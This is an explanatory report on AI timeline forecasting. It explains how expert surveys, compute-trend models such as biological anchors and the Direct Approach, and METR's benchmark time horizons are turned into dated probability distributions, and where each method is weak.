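# Combining Surveys, Compute Trends and Benchmarks in AI Timeline Forecasts: Anchoring and Calibration

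## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what evidence goes into one?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, a stated level of ability such as doing every task that people do for pay. Because the date is uncertain, a careful forecast is a probability distribution over many possible dates instead of a single year.

Forecasts of this kind are older than the current AI boom. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people in every area, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Many more people now make such forecasts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, users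 of the forecasting site Metaculus, superforecasters (people who have been among the most accurate in general forecasting tournaments), and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a special interest in AI. Every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years. The review concludes that none of their forecasts is especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

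### How to read a distribution over dates

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, each published three dates for a milestone they call Automated Coder (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Automated Coder is roughly AI good enough to replace all the software engineers at a leading AI company.

| Forecaster | 10% point | 50% point (median) | 90% point |
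|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives on or before date t. The 10% point is the date at which F(t) reaches 0.10, and the 50% and 90% points in the other two columns are defined the same way. Lifland therefore gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The remaining 10% covers both later arrival and the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

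Subtracting the probabilities at two dates gives the probability for the period between them. Lifland put 40% on the 31 months from June 2027 to January 2030, and another 40% on the almost 41 years after that. The earlier period has about sixteen times as much probability per month, so the curve rises steeply over the next few years and then has a very long tail. With only three points given, Lifland's probability for January 2040 could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and a closer estimate requires assuming a shape for the curve.

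A reader who sees only "January 2030" misses nearly all of this. Halstead's median is just one year earlier than Lifland's, but their 90% points are more than twenty years apart. A median also doesn't show how the rest of a forecast has changed. In December 2025, Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% points were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, according to the AI Futures Project. By August 2026, the median had moved two and a half years earlier and the 90% point about fifteen years earlier, while the 10% point had hardly changed. The update gave people planning around the median a reason to change their plans, but not people who were already preparing for the early case.

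The median can also mislead readers about when a forecast has failed. Lifland gave a 90% chance that no Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, so its absence then would not count against the forecast. Even if none arrives by the median date, January 2030, that is only weak evidence against it. With no other news, the remaining 50% of the probability would spread over later dates in the same proportions as before. Lifland placed 40 of those 50 percentage points on dates up to October 2070, so the chance of arrival by then would become 40/50, or 80%.

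Lifland and the two co-authors also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their forecast does not cover a deliberate pause. The August figures remain a good example of how to read a forecast, but they no longer describe what these forecasters believe. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone their model places after Automated Coder, to arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody substantially slows progress on purpose.

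### Milestones, and why their dates do not mix

Much of the literature uses "timelines" for the arrival of quite different things. Zvi makes the same complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 commentary on the new forecasts. Three milestones matter most in what follows.

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

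The same surveys' question about occupations concerns full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is the point at which this is true of every occupation. The question again excludes occupations such as jury service and concerns what people could build, whether or not anyone builds it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, misdescribe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents to set adoption aside.

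Automated Coder is much narrower, covering one kind of work at one kind of company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it most plainly as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This preference is hypothetical, and no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone will have to judge when the milestone has been reached.

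HLMI would do every task better and more cheaply than people, including writing software, so Automated Coder should come no later than HLMI. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect Automated Coder in 2030 and HLMI in 2042, but the midpoint, 2036, is not a forecast for either milestone. The gap can be very large even between milestones that sound alike. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026, researchers' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Averaging those dates gives 2070, which neither set of answers supports.

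Evidence about one milestone does not always apply to another either. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected to the November update's use of a finding about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Tadepalli accepted this as evidence about the automation of AI research. But people who expect a long wait for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything usually argue that the hard part comes after AI research is automated, for instance in collecting data from other fields, and the finding is not evidence about that later stage.

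Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Three kinds of evidence

Forecasters draw on many kinds of evidence, or cues, but rely mostly on surveys, compute trends and benchmark trends. None of these gives a date for a milestone without an extra assumption, which is often shakier than the data.

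The raw data from a survey are people's answers to questions about the future. AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and aggregate the results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve a number of judgement calls. Other surveys return to a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to questions about timelines from a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, collected in April and May 2026. Using any such result as a forecast assumes that the respondents can predict AI timelines. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research,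 which is a different skill from forecasting it.

To measure compute trends, researchers track how much computing power ("compute") developers use to train their models, how fast its price falls and how much more developers spend on it each year. They also estimate how much improvements in algorithms reduce the amount needed. Multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms gives effective compute. A developer who uses ten times the computing power, with algorithms twice as efficient, has twenty times the effective compute. A forecast also needs an estimate of how much effective compute the milestone requires. The best-known attempt at one, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based its estimates on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain. Cotra's estimates run from about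 10^24 operations to about 10^52, according to a review of timeline forecasts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

Benchmark trends track how well successive AI models do on a fixed set of test tasks. The favourite measure is now METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To get a date, a forecaster has to assume how the trend will continue and which score corresponds to the milestone. Lifland and colleagues concede that they do not know which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The forecaster also assumes that success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam rejects this assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI manages far shorter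 tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, after which there is no trend left to extend.

The three kinds of evidence overlap. A researcher who fills in a survey has probably seen the benchmark charts, and Epoch AI warns that judgement-based forecasts may already include the output of compute models. If all three point to the same decade, they can therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent sources would be.

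### Anchoring, calibration, sharpness and pooling

Anchoring is the psychological tendency to stay too close to one number or one piece of evidence. A forecaster who starts from a survey date of 2042, sees new evidence that would justify 2032, and moves only to 2040 has anchored on the survey. Closeness to a well-known number does not by itself establish anchoring, because the new evidence may be too weak to justify moving away from it.

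AI forecasters also use "anchor" in a technical sense unrelated to this bias, to mean a measurable quantity that fixes how much capability a milestone needs. Cotra's report is known for its "biological anchors", the brain and evolution figures above. Lifland and colleagues describe three "anchoring methods" for Automated Coder, based on time horizon, company revenue, and uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it). To avoid confusion, this report calls these "reference quantities" from here on and uses "anchoring" only for the bias. A forecaster can build a model on a reference quantity and still give other evidence due weight, and can anchor on a number that appears in no model, such as a colleague's median.

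A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about seventy of every hundred events they give a 70% chance should occur. Measuring calibration therefore takes many events, but each AI milestone arrives at most once. If Automated Coder came in 2035, that date would fall inside Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range and outside Kokotajlo's, but we couldn't tell from one arrival whether ranges like Lifland's contain the true date 80% of the time. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

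Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. Kokotajlo's August range spans a little over three years and Lifland's more than 43, so Kokotajlo's is much sharper. Whether it is also better depends on calibration, and a forecaster needs both. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

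Pooling merges several forecasts into one by a stated rule. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland's gives it a little over 50%, so their simple average is about 70%. Averaging them is legitimate because both forecasters answered the same question about the same milestone. The choice of rule matters. When Epoch AI pooled forecasts from very different models, the combined dates depended heavily on the weight given to each model, and even more on the averaging method.

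## How do researchers' survey answers become a timeline, and how much does the wording matter?

The longest-running source of survey dates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. Its best-known result is the year by which respondents as a group give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance. Each respondent enters only a few numbers. Analysts use these to build a curve and calculate the year from it, and respondents see neither.

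### From three answers to one curve

In 2023, AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its survey. It wrote to everyone whose address it could find who had published the previous year at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the team tries to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. It keeps the invitation vague about the topic (described in 2023 as "the future of AI progress"), pays respondents and sends many reminders. The team also had test respondents think aloud while taking the survey, to learn how they understood the questions.

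To keep the survey short, AI Impacts sends each question to a random subset of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about FAOL. Each of them gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats:

- With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents say how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived.
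- With the fixed-years wording, they give the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL).

Half of the respondents get each wording, and they keep it throughout the survey.

Three points leave most of a person's forecast blank, so the analysts fit a curve to them. Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. Let F(t) be the curve's probability that the milestone arrives within t years. For a respondent who gave the pairs (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the analysts choose the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

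(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

They then average the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%. If half the respondents gave 90% for 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the mean would be 50% and the headline date would be 2047, although no respondent gave 50% for that year.

Averaging the years directly would not work because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski, while the median was 70 years. Analysts can also take the median of the curves instead of the mean, which changes the dates considerably.

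### Two adjustable numbers, three points

A gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's points exactly, but usually not all three. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100, the median answers in 2023. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches only about 83% at year 100 and doesn't reach 90% until about year 112.

Adamczewski looked at individual fits and found that in the bad ones, the curve closely matches the middle point and either the 10% or the 90% point, but fits the other poorly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1.

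The cause is the squared error in the formula above, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Moving from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind, while moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of failure to about a sixth of what it was. Adamczewski recommends judging fits by log loss instead. Log loss adds up −[p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))] over the three points and grows very quickly when a curve is wrongly close to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski thinks it is better still to drop the gamma distribution and use flexible curves that pass through all three points.

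Adamczewski judges that flexible curves have a minimal effect on the aggregate forecast, so the bad fits mainly mislead people who want to know what individual respondents believe.

### Four rounds of HLMI dates

The respondent counts below come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' listing for the 2024 survey round. The dates come from Portfolio's report on that round.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
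|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Grace and colleagues later made small changes to their code and data cleaning, which changed the 2022 survey's date to 2060. They therefore describe the next drop as thirteen years, rather than the twelve shown in the table.

The forecast date moved only slightly earlier between 2016 and 2022, but six years had passed, so the expected wait was eight years shorter, as AI Impacts noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The big jump came in the year before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues instead of two for that survey, which could have produced a jump by itself, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider pool had no notable effect on opinion.

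Answers to more concrete questions moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 questions about particular tasks, and the 50% dates for these moved earlier by an average of one year. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change. Still, if researchers had learned a great deal about the pace of progress in that year, they might have changed these dates more. Some of the thirteen-year shift may reflect a change of mood about a distant and rather vague milestone.

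The probability is also spread very widely around the 50% date. In the 2023 aggregate, the chance of HLMI was 10% by 2027 and, by Adamczewski's calculation, did not reach 80% until 2110.

### Asking for a year or for a chance

The two wordings ask for points on the same curve, and AI Impacts assigns them at random, so the two halves should give roughly the same answers. They don't. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

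| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts asked half of the researchers for the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance, and the median answer was 20 years away, or 2043. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years. Their median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063. Two groups drawn from the same researchers therefore gave dates twenty years apart.

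The gap between the two wordings stays proportionally about the same after curve fitting and averaging. Grace and colleagues get 17 years (2040) from the fixed-probabilities half and 34 years (2057) from the fixed-years half. They weight the halves equally because they do not know which wording is more accurate, and this gives the published date of 2047. A reader with a good reason to prefer one wording could move the published date by seven to ten years using the same answers.

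The effect also appears outside HLMI, in a question about retail salespeople. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When others were asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of their answers, so most named an earlier year. It is unclear why asking about fixed years produces later dates, but one possible explanation is that respondents anchor on the numbers in the question.

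Comparisons between rounds are more reliable than any single date, because AI Impacts used both wordings each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so researchers' answers did move towards earlier dates.

### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts finds a much larger gap when it asks about occupations. The aggregate 50% date for FAOL was 2164 in the 2022 round and 2116 in 2023, and Portfolio gives 2098 for 2024. The FAOL date was 104 years after the HLMI date in the 2022 round (counting from the recalculated 2060), 69 years after in 2023 and 56 years after in 2024. The same pattern appeared in the first round, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL.

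This is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But the surveys put it half a century or more later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes last, after respondents have estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and have named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through such cases may lead them to give later dates. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may answer about when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

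The instruction about disruption cannot explain much of the gap. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If we treat those medians as one person's answers and suppose the instruction explains the whole gap, that person must think it over 90% likely that some disaster will hold science back in that time. Few researchers can believe that. The other explanations are harder to rule out, and testing them would require new versions of the questions, such as asking about FAOL without the list of jobs first.

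When Adamczewski plotted the respondents' FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100, they fell into two large groups, one near zero and the other near 100%. The HLMI answers show no such split in any year. Different readings of the FAOL question would produce a pattern like this, but so could real disagreement. In either case, the FAOL date (2116 in the published paper, 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation) falls between the two groups and doesn't represent the view of either.

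Adamczewski argues for merging the answers to both questions into one estimate. If HLMI and FAOL describe the same event, the gap between them is another wording effect, and analysts should treat it as they already treat the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Keeping the results apart lets people choose the one they like, and Adamczewski finds that reports of the survey have used the HLMI date far more often. AI Impacts conceded part of this in 2022, when it described its headline as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL data.

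The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Some of the difference from the published HLMI curve arises because Adamczewski also takes the median of the curves, while Grace and colleagues take the mean.

Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, which seems about right. If respondents had robots in mind for one question and software for the other, they were predicting the dates of different events. Reporting both curves is safer until someone finds out what causes the gap. Quoting 2047 or 2042 alone as the researchers' view leaves out the half of the evidence that points to a much later date.

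Two of Adamczewski's other suggestions are easier to accept. One is to give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, instead of a single year. The other is to show how much the respondents disagree. In the merged data, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### A standing panel with questions that resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and surveys the same people every month, whereas ESPAI sends its questions to everyone on a publication list at intervals of a year or more. Returning to the same people makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a change in who replied. The institute also surveys members of the general public for comparison, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.

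The institute can check the answers to many of the questions within a few years. One question is what share of US working hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030. Portfolio reports that the experts' figure was 18% and the public's median was 10%, and that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The institute then measures over time how accurate each group has been, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek in 2026. Nobody can check an ESPAI respondent's date for HLMI until that date has passed or HLMI has arrived.

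A panel chosen by judgement requires someone to decide who counts as an expert. It can include economists and people in industry who never publish at NeurIPS, but its averages depend on the mix of members. ESPAI's rule is crude, but anyone can inspect it, and AI Impacts gives this as a reason for writing to every author it can reach.

LEAP has had trouble with wording too. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would, when the time came, choose each as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. A critic who writes as titotal objected, and the institute then corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The average predicted share can be very different from the probability.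 Suppose every panellist felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that nearly all the rest would choose the same slower scenario. The average answer for "rapid" would be 23%, yet every panellist would think it almost certain that the slower scenario would be the most common choice.

### Who answers, and how old the answers are

Surveys add breadth to a timeline forecast because they collect dates from thousands of people who work on many kinds of AI. Respondents do not have to assume a particular growth rate for computing power or rely on a particular benchmark, so a mistake in one forecasting model does not carry directly over into the survey, even if many respondents have read about that model.

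AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023. In 2024, Portfolio reports, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Rates like these are normal for a mailing of this size. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was about 10%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger sample, more than 4,000 AI researchers, about their attitudes to the technology, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at only 4%.

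A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that the invitation does not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. This is good evidence that few people quit partway, but weaker evidence about those who never began.

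The one measured bias in the timeline answers makes the headline date too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the other respondents did. Correcting for this would probably not move the date much, because the difference in response rates is small.

Thin coverage of the leading AI companies may work in the same direction. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers see unreleased models and would have more recent evidence than most academics. But they also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, so it is hard to know how much their answers would improve the average.

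The most serious problem with the latest round is that its results came out 21 months after respondents answered. People who forecast AI more frequently have changed their minds a great deal over much shorter periods. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group moved its forecast to 2027. This is a small group with strong views, and its milestone is different from HLMI. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. It would be surprising if the survey's respondents still said 2042 today.

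Newer surveys do not update that figure. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 when AGI would arrive. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so about two thirds thought it had already arrived or would within five years. These are shares of people who each chose a single answer, so someone who is certain of a date counts the same as someone who barely leans towards it. The milestone is also easier to reach than HLMI, because Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

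## How do compute and benchmark trends become a date?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster estimates how far AI is from the milestone and how fast it is approaching, then divides the distance by the speed. Compute and time horizons both grow exponentially, so forecasters measure the distance in doublings or tenfold increases. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year and has to grow by a factor of R in total, it will take log R ÷ log g years, but forecasters disagree about both R and g.

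### Biological anchors

GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford them. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's estimate the landmark timeline forecast of the early 2020s.

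Besides the lifetime and evolution figures, Cotra's reference quantities included the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the human brain and in the genome. A parameter count gives the size of a model. To estimate the compute needed to train it, Cotra also assumed an "effective horizon", roughly how long the model has to think or act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that gets useful feedback every second needs far less training than one that gets it once a year. This horizon is an input to a compute estimate and is unrelated to METR's measurements.

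Cotra weighted the estimates by plausibility to get a probability distribution over the training requirement. Cotra also projected the largest training run a developer could afford in each year, using trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the training requirement is no larger than the effective compute a developer could afford by then. Epoch AI lists the results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

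### A growth rate that was far too low

That median now looks much too late, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to a single input. The evidence comes from John Crox, who in 2025 compared forecasts from Tom Davidson's 2023 model with newer data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model built on Cotra's and shared most of its inputs.

Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computing quite well. Their larger mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the newer data put the gain at about 200%. They also made a smaller mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

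Suppose AI is six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) short of the compute requirement, and physical computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as it did in the newer data. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7-fold a year, and the gap closes in 6 ÷ log₁₀ 4.7, or about 9 years. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year, and the gap closes in about 6 years.

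The older forecasts also slightly underestimated the growth of physical computing power. Total growth of 3.6 times a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3, implies that physical computing power grows about 2.8 times a year. At those rates, closing the same gap takalmost 11 years. Correcting only the figure for computing power shortens this to 9 years, and correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens it to 6.5 years. When Crox put all the newer figures into Davidson's model, the model's date moved from 2043 to 2030.

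The biological quantities drew more criticism at the time but contributed less to the forecast's error. When effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only about one year. Astral Codex Ten also finds that the very high and very low quantities roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with an effective horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

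Cotra took the algorithmic figure mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved about every 16 months up to 2019, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than they would towards transformative AI, and so assumed a longer halving time of about 32 months, or a gain of 30% a year. This adjustment went in the wrong direction, and even the original figure would have been much too low. Later research found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, than on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra had written that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it.

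The newer figure of 200% is also uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year, and the six-order gap would take a little over seven years to close. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model and scored the models on fairly easy tests, so their result may be too low for the largest models, for the same reason that AlexNet was misleading.

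Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, one of the model's early critics, rightly argued that it was overconfident because it used single fixed values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A model that allowed for annual algorithmic gains anywhere between 30% and 200% would have put much more probability on early dates. Cotra's model put less than 10% on dates as early as the median that forecasters commonly give today.

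Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the more basic objection that researchers would find a new approach to AI that made such compute estimates irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened so far. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI could arrive before the 2050s in two ways. Either the existing approach would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or people would invent another one. Current evidence suggests that the existing approach is succeeding sooner.

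### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaces the biology with measurements of language models. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Experiments show that loss L falls along a smooth curve as training compute C grows:

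L(C) = E + k·C^(−α)

Here k and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and E is the loss of a perfect predictor. E is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

The difference L − E determines how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a person's. If the difference is 0.01, each token adds on average 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the judge's odds. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes a total of about 3, or around 300 tokens. If the difference is 0.001, the judge needs around 3,000 tokens.

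A forecaster chooses a length of text, such as that of a scientific paper, and calculates how much compute it would take to train a model that could write that much before a judge could tell it from human writing. Such a model should also be able to do the work that goes into the paper. The forecaster then uses projected growth in effective compute to estimate when that much will be available, as in Cotra's model. The result is best read as an upper limit on the compute required, because AI may be able to do a job without perfectly imitating the people who do it now. Forecasters have to use their own judgement to set the length of text and the skill of the judge.

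### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can check an estimate of the compute needed for a milestone until the milestone is reached. Benchmarks measure what AI can do today, but most don't last long enough to show a long trend. METR got around this by combining three sets of tasks and using the time a skilled person needs as a common scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest set has research problems that experts are given eight hours to work on.

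METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Each AI model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code.
3. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
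4. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones in an S shape. For a task that takes a person t minutes, one way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here a represents how capable the model is, and b represents how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. The 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b) minutes, where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds for an 80% success rate. If b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

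A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

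METR then plots horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

### From a horizon to a date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A METR note on the measure's limits, by one of the measure's main authors, gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). If a milestone needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, the horizon has to grow 415-fold, or log₂ 415 ≈ 8.7 doublings. Counting from the model's release, that takes until October 2028 (35 months) if the horizon doubles every four months, and until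 December 2030 (61 months) if it doubles every seven.

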